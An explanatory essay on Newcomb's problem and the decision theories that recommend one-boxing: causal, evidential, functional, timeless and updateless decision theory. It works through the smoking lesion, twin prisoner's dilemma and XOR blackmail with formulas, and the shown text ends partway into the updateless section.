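# One-boxing in Newcomb's problem: the decision theories that recommend it and how far they depend on acausal reasoning

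## What is Newcomb's problem, and what makes a reason for choosing acausal?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what will follow. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. The agent makes a single choice between two options, with known sums of money at stake. The problem remains in dispute because two principles of choice that each seem sensible lead to opposite choices. The dispute raises the more general question of whether a fact can count in favour of an act that does nothing to bring that fact about.

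### The boxes and the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with a strong record examines the chooser and forecasts what she will do. It then sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor has forecast that she will take only that box, or nothing if it has forecast that she will take both. The predictor then leaves, and the chooser decides with the contents already fixed. She knows the rules and the predictor's record, but not the forecast. She can take just the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside.

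| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Versions of the problem differ in detail. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who restated the puzzle and answered readers' letters about it. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and wrote only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in it. To close a loophole, he added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to decide by some random event. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes the now familiar version with one transparent box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which is convenient for arithmetic.

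The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that most tellings leave out. The predictor belongs to the ordinary physical world and cannot see the future. The chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might causally influence the forecast. She cares only about the money from this one episode, not about building a reputation for later rounds. Nothing she knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, should change her estimate of the probability that the forecast matches her choice, whichever choice she makes. The evidential case for one-boxing depends on this last condition.

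### The causal answer

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. A chooser who follows it begins by separating what her act can affect from what it cannot. She can affect whether she walks off with the transparent box. She cannot affect what is in the opaque one. So she gives "the opaque box is full" some probability p, and she holds p at the same value while she works out what each option is worth:

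- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p. If she thinks the box is probably empty, with p at 0.01, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she thinks it is probably full, with p at 0.99, the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $991,000.

She does not need a value for p. One act dominates another when it gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns of the table. Nozick supported this argument with a variant in which the opaque box has a transparent back and someone has been looking into it for a week. The observer knows which column is the real one and can see that, in either case, taking both boxes would leave the chooser $1,000 richer.

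Some of Gardner's readers thought this argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them. The two-boxer fully expects to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000, but she still thinks taking both boxes is the better choice. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a causal decision theorist can accept that one-boxing is evidence of a full box. She gives that evidence no role in comparing the two acts.

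### The evidential answer

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that the act is done. The chooser supposes that she has one-boxed, revises all her probabilities in the light of that supposition, and works out what she should then expect to receive. She does the same for two-boxing and picks the act with the higher figure. The probability of a full box therefore differs between the two calculations. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time about both kinds of chooser:

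- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The gap is so wide that the predictor could be far worse and one-boxing would still win. Write r for its accuracy. One-boxing is then worth r × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, because the two-boxer always has the $1,000 and also finds the million whenever the predictor has slipped up. One-boxing is worth more when

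(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that 2r − 1 must exceed 0.001, and so r must exceed 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold reflects the ratio of the two prizes. If the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, Neal notes, any accuracy above 0.55 would do.

According to Neal, Nozick presumed in 1969 that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6, and he regarded near certainty as crucial to the puzzle. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people, and points out that later writers commonly discuss a predictor who is right 90% of the time. At 0.6, EDT still clearly favors one-boxing, which it values at $600,000, over two-boxing, which it values at $401,000. So a person who one-boxes against a near-perfect predictor but two-boxes against a mediocre one is probably not relying on EDT's calculation,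 or at least not on that alone.

### How people answer

The web essay *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's remark that people "seem to divide almost evenly" on the problem, with each half thinking the other silly. Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in to try to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or contradictory, and five proposed some form of cheating.

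More academic philosophers favour two-boxing than one-boxing. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers around the world, 39% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, with 31% classed as "other" (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

The lean towards two-boxing becomes a large majority among specialists. In the breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of decision theorists favour two boxes and 21% favour one. There were only 48 of them, but the gap is too wide to put down to the size of the group. It is harder to say what the gap is evidence of, because specialists have examined the arguments more closely than anyone else but have also learned the subject from one another. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which summarises all the polls that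 the researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find, reports that people outside philosophy tend to one-box.

### When dominance applies

Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner objected that the dominance argument takes "full" and "empty" as the possible states of the world, even though those states are not probabilistically independent of the act. A full box is much more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Suppose the states are instead "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither act dominates, so the chooser has to use expected value. This suggests that dominance should be used only when the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one performs.

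Nozick had formulated that rule in 1969 and rejected it because of a case about inheritance. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also produces a tendency towards scholarly pursuits, and the other did not. The son must decide between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer the academic life whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing it would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice may rightly change his estimate of who his father was, but it does not affect who his father was. Nozick concluded that dominance depends on whether the acts influence the states, not just our judgement about the states.

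Nozick cautioned that a clear case does not settle a difficult one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes the second case difficult may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers the parallel has to explain why Newcomb's problem seems less clear, and the explanation must not give grounds for a different answer. He likewise expected an argument from the one-boxers who had written that the problem is equivalent to one in which the chooser moves first, in the open.

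### Causes, correlations and acausal dependence

An act and a fact can be correlated because the act causes the fact. If someone waters a wilting plant, it is upright the next day, but it would have stayed limp if she hadn't watered it. This is causal dependence, and under every theory discussed here, it can guide a choice.

They can also go together without any such effect. People who buy cough syrup in the evening are more likely than others to have a fever in the morning, because an infection leads to both. Not buying the syrup wouldn't prevent the fever. Nearly everyone would call this mere correlation and think it foolish to avoid buying the syrup because of it.

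Acausal dependence is a link between a choice and a fact that the choice does not cause, where the link still guides the choice. For example, a citizen may know that her ballot will almost certainly not change the result of an election. But she believes that thousands of people with her outlook are weighing the same considerations at the same moment, and that if her reasoning leads her to stay at home, theirs probably will too. So she votes. Her ballot does not cause the others to vote, but she treats what they do as a reason to cast it. Neal thinks this is a mistake, and that a person who cared only about the result and the trouble of voting would do better to reason causally and stay at home. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such voters can form successful coalitions by reasoning this way.

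In Newcomb's problem, a reason for one-boxing is acausal when the chooser treats "if I one-box, the box is probably full" as a reason to one-box, knowing that her choice puts nothing inside it. The match between forecast and choice still has ordinary causes. The chooser's character and habits of thought exist before the predictor examines her, and they shape both what the predictor finds and what she later does.

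The line between mere correlation and acausal dependence is therefore part of the dispute. A causal decision theorist thinks that the two boxes and the cough syrup are the same kind of case, and that neither link should guide anyone. EDT draws no line either, but it counts any correlation that remains after accounting for everything the chooser knows. A position in between could give weight to some non-causal links and not others. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. A person who sees one of them display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 can be nearly sure what the other will display, although neither affects the other. The outputs agree because both machines perform the same calculation, which seems a tighter connection than the one between syrup and fever.

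### The smoking lesion

Most philosophers who reject EDT do so because of cases like Nozick's scholar who is unsure who his father is. The standard case is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and state with numbers that match Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell directly whether she has the lesion.

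Suppose that 60% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of abstainers do. An agent who follows EDT calculates that smokers have a 0.402 probability of avoiding cancer and abstainers 0.892. Smoking is then worth $403,000 and abstaining $892,000, so she abstains. She would still abstain even if the lesion were only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, finds smoking $1,000 better, and smokes.

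Here EDT looks foolish, because the agent gives up a pleasure and gets no protection in return. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that a statistician would recognise the error as confounding, in which a common cause makes an exposure and a disease go together. On Sjölander's account, EDT compares the average welfare of people who in fact smoke with that of people who don't, whereas CDT compares how the whole population would fare if everyone smoked with how it would fare if nobody did. The economist William Bamberger had made much the same complaint about Newcomb's problem in his letter to Gardner. He wrote that one-boxers compare the average takings of two groups of people, when they should compare what one individual would get from each of her options.

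If the two problems are alike, one-boxing is a mistake for the same reason that abstaining from smoking is. In both, a process that the agent's choice cannot affect has already settled whether she gets the equivalent of $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000 as well. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two cases the same way, either smoking and taking both boxes or abstaining and taking one. Few people find abstaining attractive, so the argument favors two-boxing.

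### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people love smoking, the agent can notice the craving, or "tickle", before she decides anything. The craving is her evidence about the lesion. Once she has taken it into account, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence, because among people who share her craving, smokers are no more likely than abstainers to have the lesion. The probability of cancer is then the same for both acts, so EDT's calculation is the same as CDT's, and she smokes.

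Not every common cause produces a noticeable feeling. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore generalised the argument, and Huttegger sets out the result. Eells assumed that a common cause, whatever it is, can lead a rational person to act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, her act gives her no further information about the common cause. Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle". Richard Jeffrey, who had developed EDT, gave a version in which the relevant beliefs and desires are those the agent holds at the end of deliberation.

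The reply works equally well on Newcomb's problem, which is trouble for anyone who wants to one-box. Some feature of the chooser allows the predictor to forecast her choice. If that feature acts through her beliefs and desires, and she knows them, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box. The probability that the box is full is again the same p for both acts, so EDT recommends two-boxing, whose expected value is $1,000 higher. Neal discusses a story in which this happens without any subtle introspection. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, then fills the boxes. She is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and one-boxing would give her no further evidence that it is full.

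Neal concludes that the story is not a proper Newcomb problem, because it breaks the condition that nothing the chooser knows about herself should alter her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. The same point applies to the metatickle. EDT recommends one-boxing if her choice is still correlated with the prediction after she accounts for what she knows about her own mind; otherwise it recommends two-boxing. Stipulating that the condition holds does not fully settle the question, since Eells could answer that a fully rational and self-aware chooser would never satisfy it.

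It is doubtful whether real or even ideal choosers have that much self-knowledge. Huttegger objects that Eells and Jeffrey said too little about where the relevant beliefs come from and how deliberation changes them. Huttegger also reports a result by Skyrms that, even granting Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions, their picture of deliberation does not reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement. In Huttegger's own model of deliberation, the two theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

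Without the tickle defence, EDT recommends taking one box but also giving up smoking for no benefit. Adding the defence makes EDT recommend smoking, but it may then no longer recommend taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who smokes and takes one box. They argue that Newcomb's problem and the smoking case are not analogous in this respect, because the predictor makes its forecast by modelling how the agent reasons and the lesion involves no such modelling.

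## How does functional decision theory arrive at one box?

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates the possible results of her current reasoning, rather than the physical acts open to her. A good predictor has already worked out the result of that reasoning. If she supposes that it results in a different choice, she must also suppose a different prediction, and therefore a different amount in the opaque box. FDT draws on Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality and Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

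### Superrationality

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1983) discusses a version played only once. If both players cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason in the usual way get $1 each instead of the $3 each they would get by cooperating. This analysis made Hofstadter uncomfortable, so he wrote to twenty friends about it.

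His alternative starts from the idea that "[i]f reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer," so rational players will either all cooperate or all defect. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) sets this out as a procedure for symmetric games, in which the players face the same options and payoffs. The player assumes that there is exactly one rational choice. Her opponent is in the same position and will make that choice too, so she can ignore the outcomes in which they differ. That leaves $3 each if they cooperate or $1 each if they defect, so she cooperates. The players' choices agree without any signal passing between them, because they apply the same logic to the same assumptions.

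In the Nash equilibrium of standard game theory, by contrast, each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices, which she holds fixed while considering her own. In another 2017 paper, Fourny associates two-boxing with this way of thinking, since the two-boxer treats her choice as independent of the past, and one-boxing with reasoning that does not hold the others' choices fixed.

Hofstadter's argument does not transfer directly to Newcomb's problem, which is not symmetric, because the predictor has no boxes to choose between and nothing to win. Hofstadter also did not publish a full theory, as Demski and others note in an online reference entry on superrationality, but conveyed the idea through the prisoner's dilemma and other examples. Extending the idea to a predictor required a more general account of when an agent can learn about another's reasoning from her own.

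### Timeless decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) presents his theory as a formal version of superrationality. He makes two changes to causal diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects.

The first change allows a diagram to include uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. A trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so she gives each number a probability of 50%. She should also give a probability of 50% to both displays showing 669,186, because the displays will agree. If she treated them as independent, she would give it only 25%.

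An ordinary causal diagram cannot easily represent this. It would trace the agreement to a common cause, such as the factory that made both calculators. But the observer already knows the complete physical state of each calculator, so learning about the factory would tell her nothing more about either display, and the diagram implies that the two displays are independent. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. He uses the node to represent how the observer's uncertainty behaves, not a physical effect of the number on the machines. If she learned the product from a third calculator, she would know what both displays were going to show.

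Yudkowsky's second change is to represent the agent's decision as the output of a computation. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., put the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill Andy's opaque box only if the copy takes the opaque box alone. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. He and the copy run the same computation, so the diagram has a single node for its output, with an arrow to each of their choices. If Andy supposes that the computation outputs two-boxing, he must also suppose that the copy two-boxed and that his opaque box is empty, so he takes one box.

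The predictor does not need an exact copy. It could leave out whatever makes no difference to Andy's decision, such as the colour of the walls. Similarly, the mathematician Gauss is supposed to have found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 as a schoolboy without adding them one by one, and he got the same answer the slow method would have given.

Yudkowsky also accuses causal decision theorists of treating themselves as a special case. His example is Bob, who has watched the predictor succeed in a thousand games. When Bob sees a stranger take one box, he confidently expects it to contain $1,000,000. When his own turn comes, he switches to a diagram in which his choice has no causes and bears no relation to the prediction. Yudkowsky thinks he should keep the diagram that has worked a thousand times. A causal decision theorist can answer that Bob uses one diagram to infer what the stranger's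 choice indicates and the other to work out what his own choice would change. Switching is a fault only if the same diagram ought to serve both purposes, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Yudkowsky put off fully formalizing his decision procedure. In 2017, he and Nate Soares set out FDT, which keeps the procedure's central idea and gives it an explicit formula.

### What FDT has the agent do

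Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The function takes in the agent's beliefs, goals and observations, and it returns an act. To decide, she goes through four steps:

1. She supposes that the function returns a particular act, such as one-boxing.
2. She changes everything in her picture of the world that depends on that output, and leaves everything else as it was.
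3. She works out how good the result would be.
4. She repeats this for each of the other acts, then performs the act with the best result.

The second step requires specifying what depends on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, even if neither affects the other.

The two distant calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048 are linked in this way. Someone who has read one display cannot be certain what the other shows, because she might have misread the first or a cosmic ray might have upset a circuit, but such errors only weaken the link. The calculators do not need a shared history. If humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe had each discovered arithmetic and built calculators, the displays would still agree.

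Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. If the calculator gave a different answer, she would write something different, so her note depends on the calculation as well as on the machine. But suppose the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the colours don't depend on each other in any way.

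In Newcomb's problem the two systems are the agent and whatever the predictor uses to represent her, such as a computer simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the academic statement of the theory by Levinstein and Soares (2020), summarizes the advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Both papers acknowledge that this advice is awkward, because a fixed function has only one output for a given input, so all but one of the agent's suppositions are counterpossibles.

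### The formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories in the same form, so that a reader can see exactly where they part:

- EDT(P, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

A is the set of available acts, and a is any one of them. "Argmax" means "choose the a for which the following quantity is largest". V is the value of the outcome to the agent, and E is its expected value under her probabilities, P. OBS is what she observes, x is what she has in fact observed, and ACT is the act she performs. The vertical bar means "given".

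G is a graph of what depends on what. CDT's graph shows only causal dependence, while FDT's also shows logical and mathematical dependence, such as the arrow from a sum to the calculators that compute it. The operator "do", which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention, in which the agent sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that can be reached by following the arrows forward from it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

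A choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill shows how "given" differs from "do". Given that a sensible person took the $1 bill, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was buying such bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, with nothing else changed, she would be $99 poorer. EDT uses "given", while CDT and FDT both use "do". Under CDT the agent sets her physical act, and under FDT she sets the output of the procedure that produces the act.

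On the left side of its formula, FDT is the procedure, while inside the brackets it names a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever the procedure will return. (Yudkowsky and Soares underline the symbols inside the brackets to mark the difference.) This isn't circular, because the agent can have a variable for the answer before she knows the answer, just as she can write "let n be the product of 678 and 987" before multiplying.

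Levinstein and Soares write out the same expected value as a sum:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(o[a, s])

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. The outcome of act a in state s is o[a, s], and u is how good the agent judges that outcome to be. Both papers mention a preferred version with a somewhat different formula. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent selects a whole policy instead of a single act, but that makes no difference to the cases here.

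The three theories give the same advice whenever the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. Most everyday choices are roughly like this. The theories can give different advice when someone has predicted the act, or when another agent reasons the same way as the one choosing.

### Newcomb's problem worked through

In FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, the top node is the function's output. Arrows run from it to the agent's act and to the prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the act together determine the payoff.

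CDT's graph has much the same shape, with the agent's predisposition at the top. But a causal decision theorist intervenes on the act, which cuts it off from the predisposition and leaves the prediction unchanged. An agent who follows FDT intervenes at the top of the graph, which changes both the act and the prediction. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the box is full with probability 0.99 if the output is one-boxing and 0.01 if it is two-boxing. EDT uses the same probabilities, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000.

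She therefore takes one box. More generally, let f₁ be the probability that the box is full if her procedure returns one-boxing, and f₂ the probability if it returns two-boxing. One-boxing is better when

(f₁ − f₂) × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that f₁ must exceed f₂ by more than 0.001. Here the difference is 0.98. EDT uses the same inequality but fills in f₁ and f₂ with ordinary conditional probabilities. For a causal decision theorist f₁ and f₂ are always equal, so the inequality never holds.

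One objection is that this agent knows she is going to one-box, so she is 99% sure that the box is full and might as well take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she cannot suppose that her act changes while the result of the reasoning behind it stays the same. For her to two-box, her procedure would have to return two-boxing, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the box empty. She does not need to believe that a signal travels back in time, and she doesn't.

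The dominance argument for causal decision theory (CDT) compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the agent instead holds fixed the link between act and prediction, switching to two boxes leaves her worse off. They conclude that each theory has its own version of dominance, and that citing dominance in favour of CDT only restates CDT. The same point limits what FDT's version can prove, since a causal decision theorist would reject holding that link fixed and would add that a calculator doesn't choose what it displays.

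### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two know that they reason in the same way, and they choose in separate rooms. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal decision theorist reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

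An agent who follows FDT chooses what her reasoning will conclude, and that conclusion is the same in both rooms. She gets $1,000,000 if it is to cooperate and $1,000 if it is to defect, so she cooperates.

This is close to Hofstadter's argument, but Hofstadter expected any two ideally rational players to reach the same answer. FDT recommends cooperating only if the other player's choice depends on the procedure that the agent is running. An FDT agent should therefore defect against a causal decision theorist, who will defect in any case.

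Most real opponents fall somewhere between a twin and a stranger. Levinstein and Soares want the link to hold when the other player runs a close approximation of the agent's procedure, but they admit that nobody has a full theory of how similar the two procedures must be. The advice is clear for exact twins but much less so for two people who went to the same school and think in similar ways.

### Why FDT smokes in the lesion case

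EDT and CDT can treat the smoking lesion problem and Newcomb's problem alike because the two have the same structure and payoffs. FDT cannot, because its graphs of the two problems differ. The lesion does not contain a model of the agent's reasoning, so in the smoking lesion graph the function's output has an arrow to the act but none to the cancer.

To make the case precise, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion affects what the agent wants. With it she values smoking at $1,000, and without it she slightly dislikes smoking. There are then two functions she might be running, one for each set of desires, and she cannot tell which. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion. A person with the lesion has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, worth $10,000, and a person without it has a 99% chance, worth $990,000. Let q be the probability that she would smoke if she lacked the lesion.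 If the function that goes with the lesion returns smoking, the expected value is

p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

If it returns abstaining, the expected value is

p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

The probability of the lesion is p in both lines, and the second term is the same. Smoking is worth p × $1,000 more, so she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a reason to separate the two problems that does not presuppose FDT. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself in advance would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke, because that would not affect the lesion. So the problems differ by her own standards. She can still reply that the difference matters only before the prediction, which has already been made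 when she faces the boxes.

The lesion case is weaker evidence for FDT than it first appears. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the case badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. It requires an agent who does not know her own desires. It also assumes that smoking is correlated with the lesion, which could not be true in a population of agents who all followed EDT, because none of them would smoke.

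Levinstein and Soares consider a harder case of the same kind, taken from the philosopher James Joyce. A would-be assassin wants to rid her country of a despot. A hit is worth 10 and a miss is worth −30. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore miss, and the average shooter scores about −17.

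Even so, FDT recommends shooting on one way of filling in the details. Levinstein and Soares argue that a lesion can only change which procedure a person runs or override her reasoning, not change the output of a fixed function. When her reasoning is in control, her chance of having the lesion is still 20%, and shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

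### Predictors that read a trait

The same distinction leads FDT to two-box against some predictors. In an example from Levinstein and Soares, the predictor looks only at eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. The agent has blue eyes and knows how the predictor works. Her eyes would be the same colour if her decision procedure had a different output, so the prediction would be the same too. The difference between f₁ and f₂ is therefore zero, and she takes both boxes.

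In a variant of this case, the predictor uses a gene she cannot check instead of eye colour. Most carriers two-box, most other people one-box, and the predictor fills the box only for people without the gene. FDT still recommends two-boxing, because her procedure's output does not alter her genes. EDT can recommend one-boxing, because taking one box is evidence that she is not a carrier. In the eye-colour case, EDT recommends two-boxing too, because she, like the philosophy student facing the oracle, already knows the trait.

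A long record of correct forecasts is therefore not enough for FDT. The agent also needs some idea of how the predictor makes them. Elsewhere in their paper, Levinstein and Soares write that a reliable predictor's decision will depend on the agent's algorithm, whatever method the predictor uses. This seems to conflict with their eye-colour case. The two are consistent only if "reliable" means that the predictor would still have been right had the agent's procedure given a different answer. A predictor who reads genes could have an excellent record without being reliable in this sense.

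Even a small chance that the predictor simulates the agent's reasoning would often be enough to make her one-box. Levinstein and Soares allow for an agent who is unsure which graph is correct and weights each by its probability. Suppose she is 99% sure that the predictor reads a gene, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it simulates her reasoning with 99% accuracy. The difference between f₁ and f₂ is then 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, nearly ten times the difference one-boxing requires. She would two-box only if she thought the chance of a simulation was below about one in a thousand.

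### Where FDT and EDT agree for different reasons

FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing against the simulating predictor and cooperating with the twin, with the same expected payoffs. An evidential decision theorist one-boxes because doing so is evidence that the opaque box contains the money, whereas a functional decision theorist one-boxes because the box's contents depend on the procedure whose output she is choosing.

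EDT's advice depends on what the agent already expects to do. If she is certain that she will two-box, she gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so she cannot calculate the expected payoff conditional on it. EDT then leaves her with two-boxing. FDT avoids this problem because its calculation does not use her forecast of her own act.

EDT can still recommend the wrong action when the agent allows for a little doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her, so EDT recommends the $1. CDT and FDT both recommend the $100, because taking it does not cause a ray to strike.

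The two theories disagree most clearly in a case called XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this, and she must decide whether to pay.

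EDT recommends paying because, given that the letter has arrived, there are certainly no termites if she pays and certainly termites if she refuses. The tickle defence does not change this, because the link between paying and termites remains even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

FDT recommends refusing, because whether there are termites does not depend on her decision procedure. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If her procedure returns paying, she loses $1,000,000 with probability t, when no letter comes, and $1,000 with probability 1 − t, when one does. If it returns refusing, she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and nothing otherwise. Refusing therefore saves her (1 − t) × $1,000 on average. Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 whether or not a letter arrives, which makes the saving slightly larger, but FDT still recommends refusing.

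CDT also recommends refusing, but a causal decision theorist supposes that if she had paid, the same letter would still have arrived at the same infested house. An agent who follows FDT supposes that the letter would never have come. An evidential decision theorist could point out that everyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house. This is because the predictor writes to such people only when their houses are already sound. Their willingness to pay affects whether the letter arrives but doesn't change the number of infested houses.

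## What does updateless decision theory add?

In XOR blackmail, an agent who follows FDT still gives weight, after receiving the letter, to what would have happened if no letter had come. Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes this a general rule. The agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before she observed anything, rather than the best act given what she now knows. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make, and she does what the chosen policy prescribes for the observation she has made. In the ordinary Newcomb problem she takes one box, as she would under FDT. UDT's more surprising advice concerns agents who learn something important before they choose.

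### Dai's proposal

The computer engineer Wei Dai combined ideas from an online forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), before Yudkowsky had published timeless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which records all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y.

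Dai then considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with that input would receive Y. Any program containing a different routine that always gives the same output as S would also be affected. Dai treats the physical world as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it, so the predictor's forecasting routine in Newcomb's problem is another part of the world program, and its result varies with S's output.

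McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The agent may care about several programs, because she is unsure which describes her world. E is one complete account of how all of them might run, and the sum covers every such account. U(E) is the value the agent assigns to that account. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. EU_X(Y) is therefore the expected utility of returning Y on input X, and the algorithm returns the Y that maximizes it. Dai calls M the "mathematical intuition" but does not explain how it works, and he lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

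A standard Bayesian agent sets the probability of the worlds that its input rules out to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's formula omits this step. Dai's agent ignores a world only if the agent's output makes no difference there.

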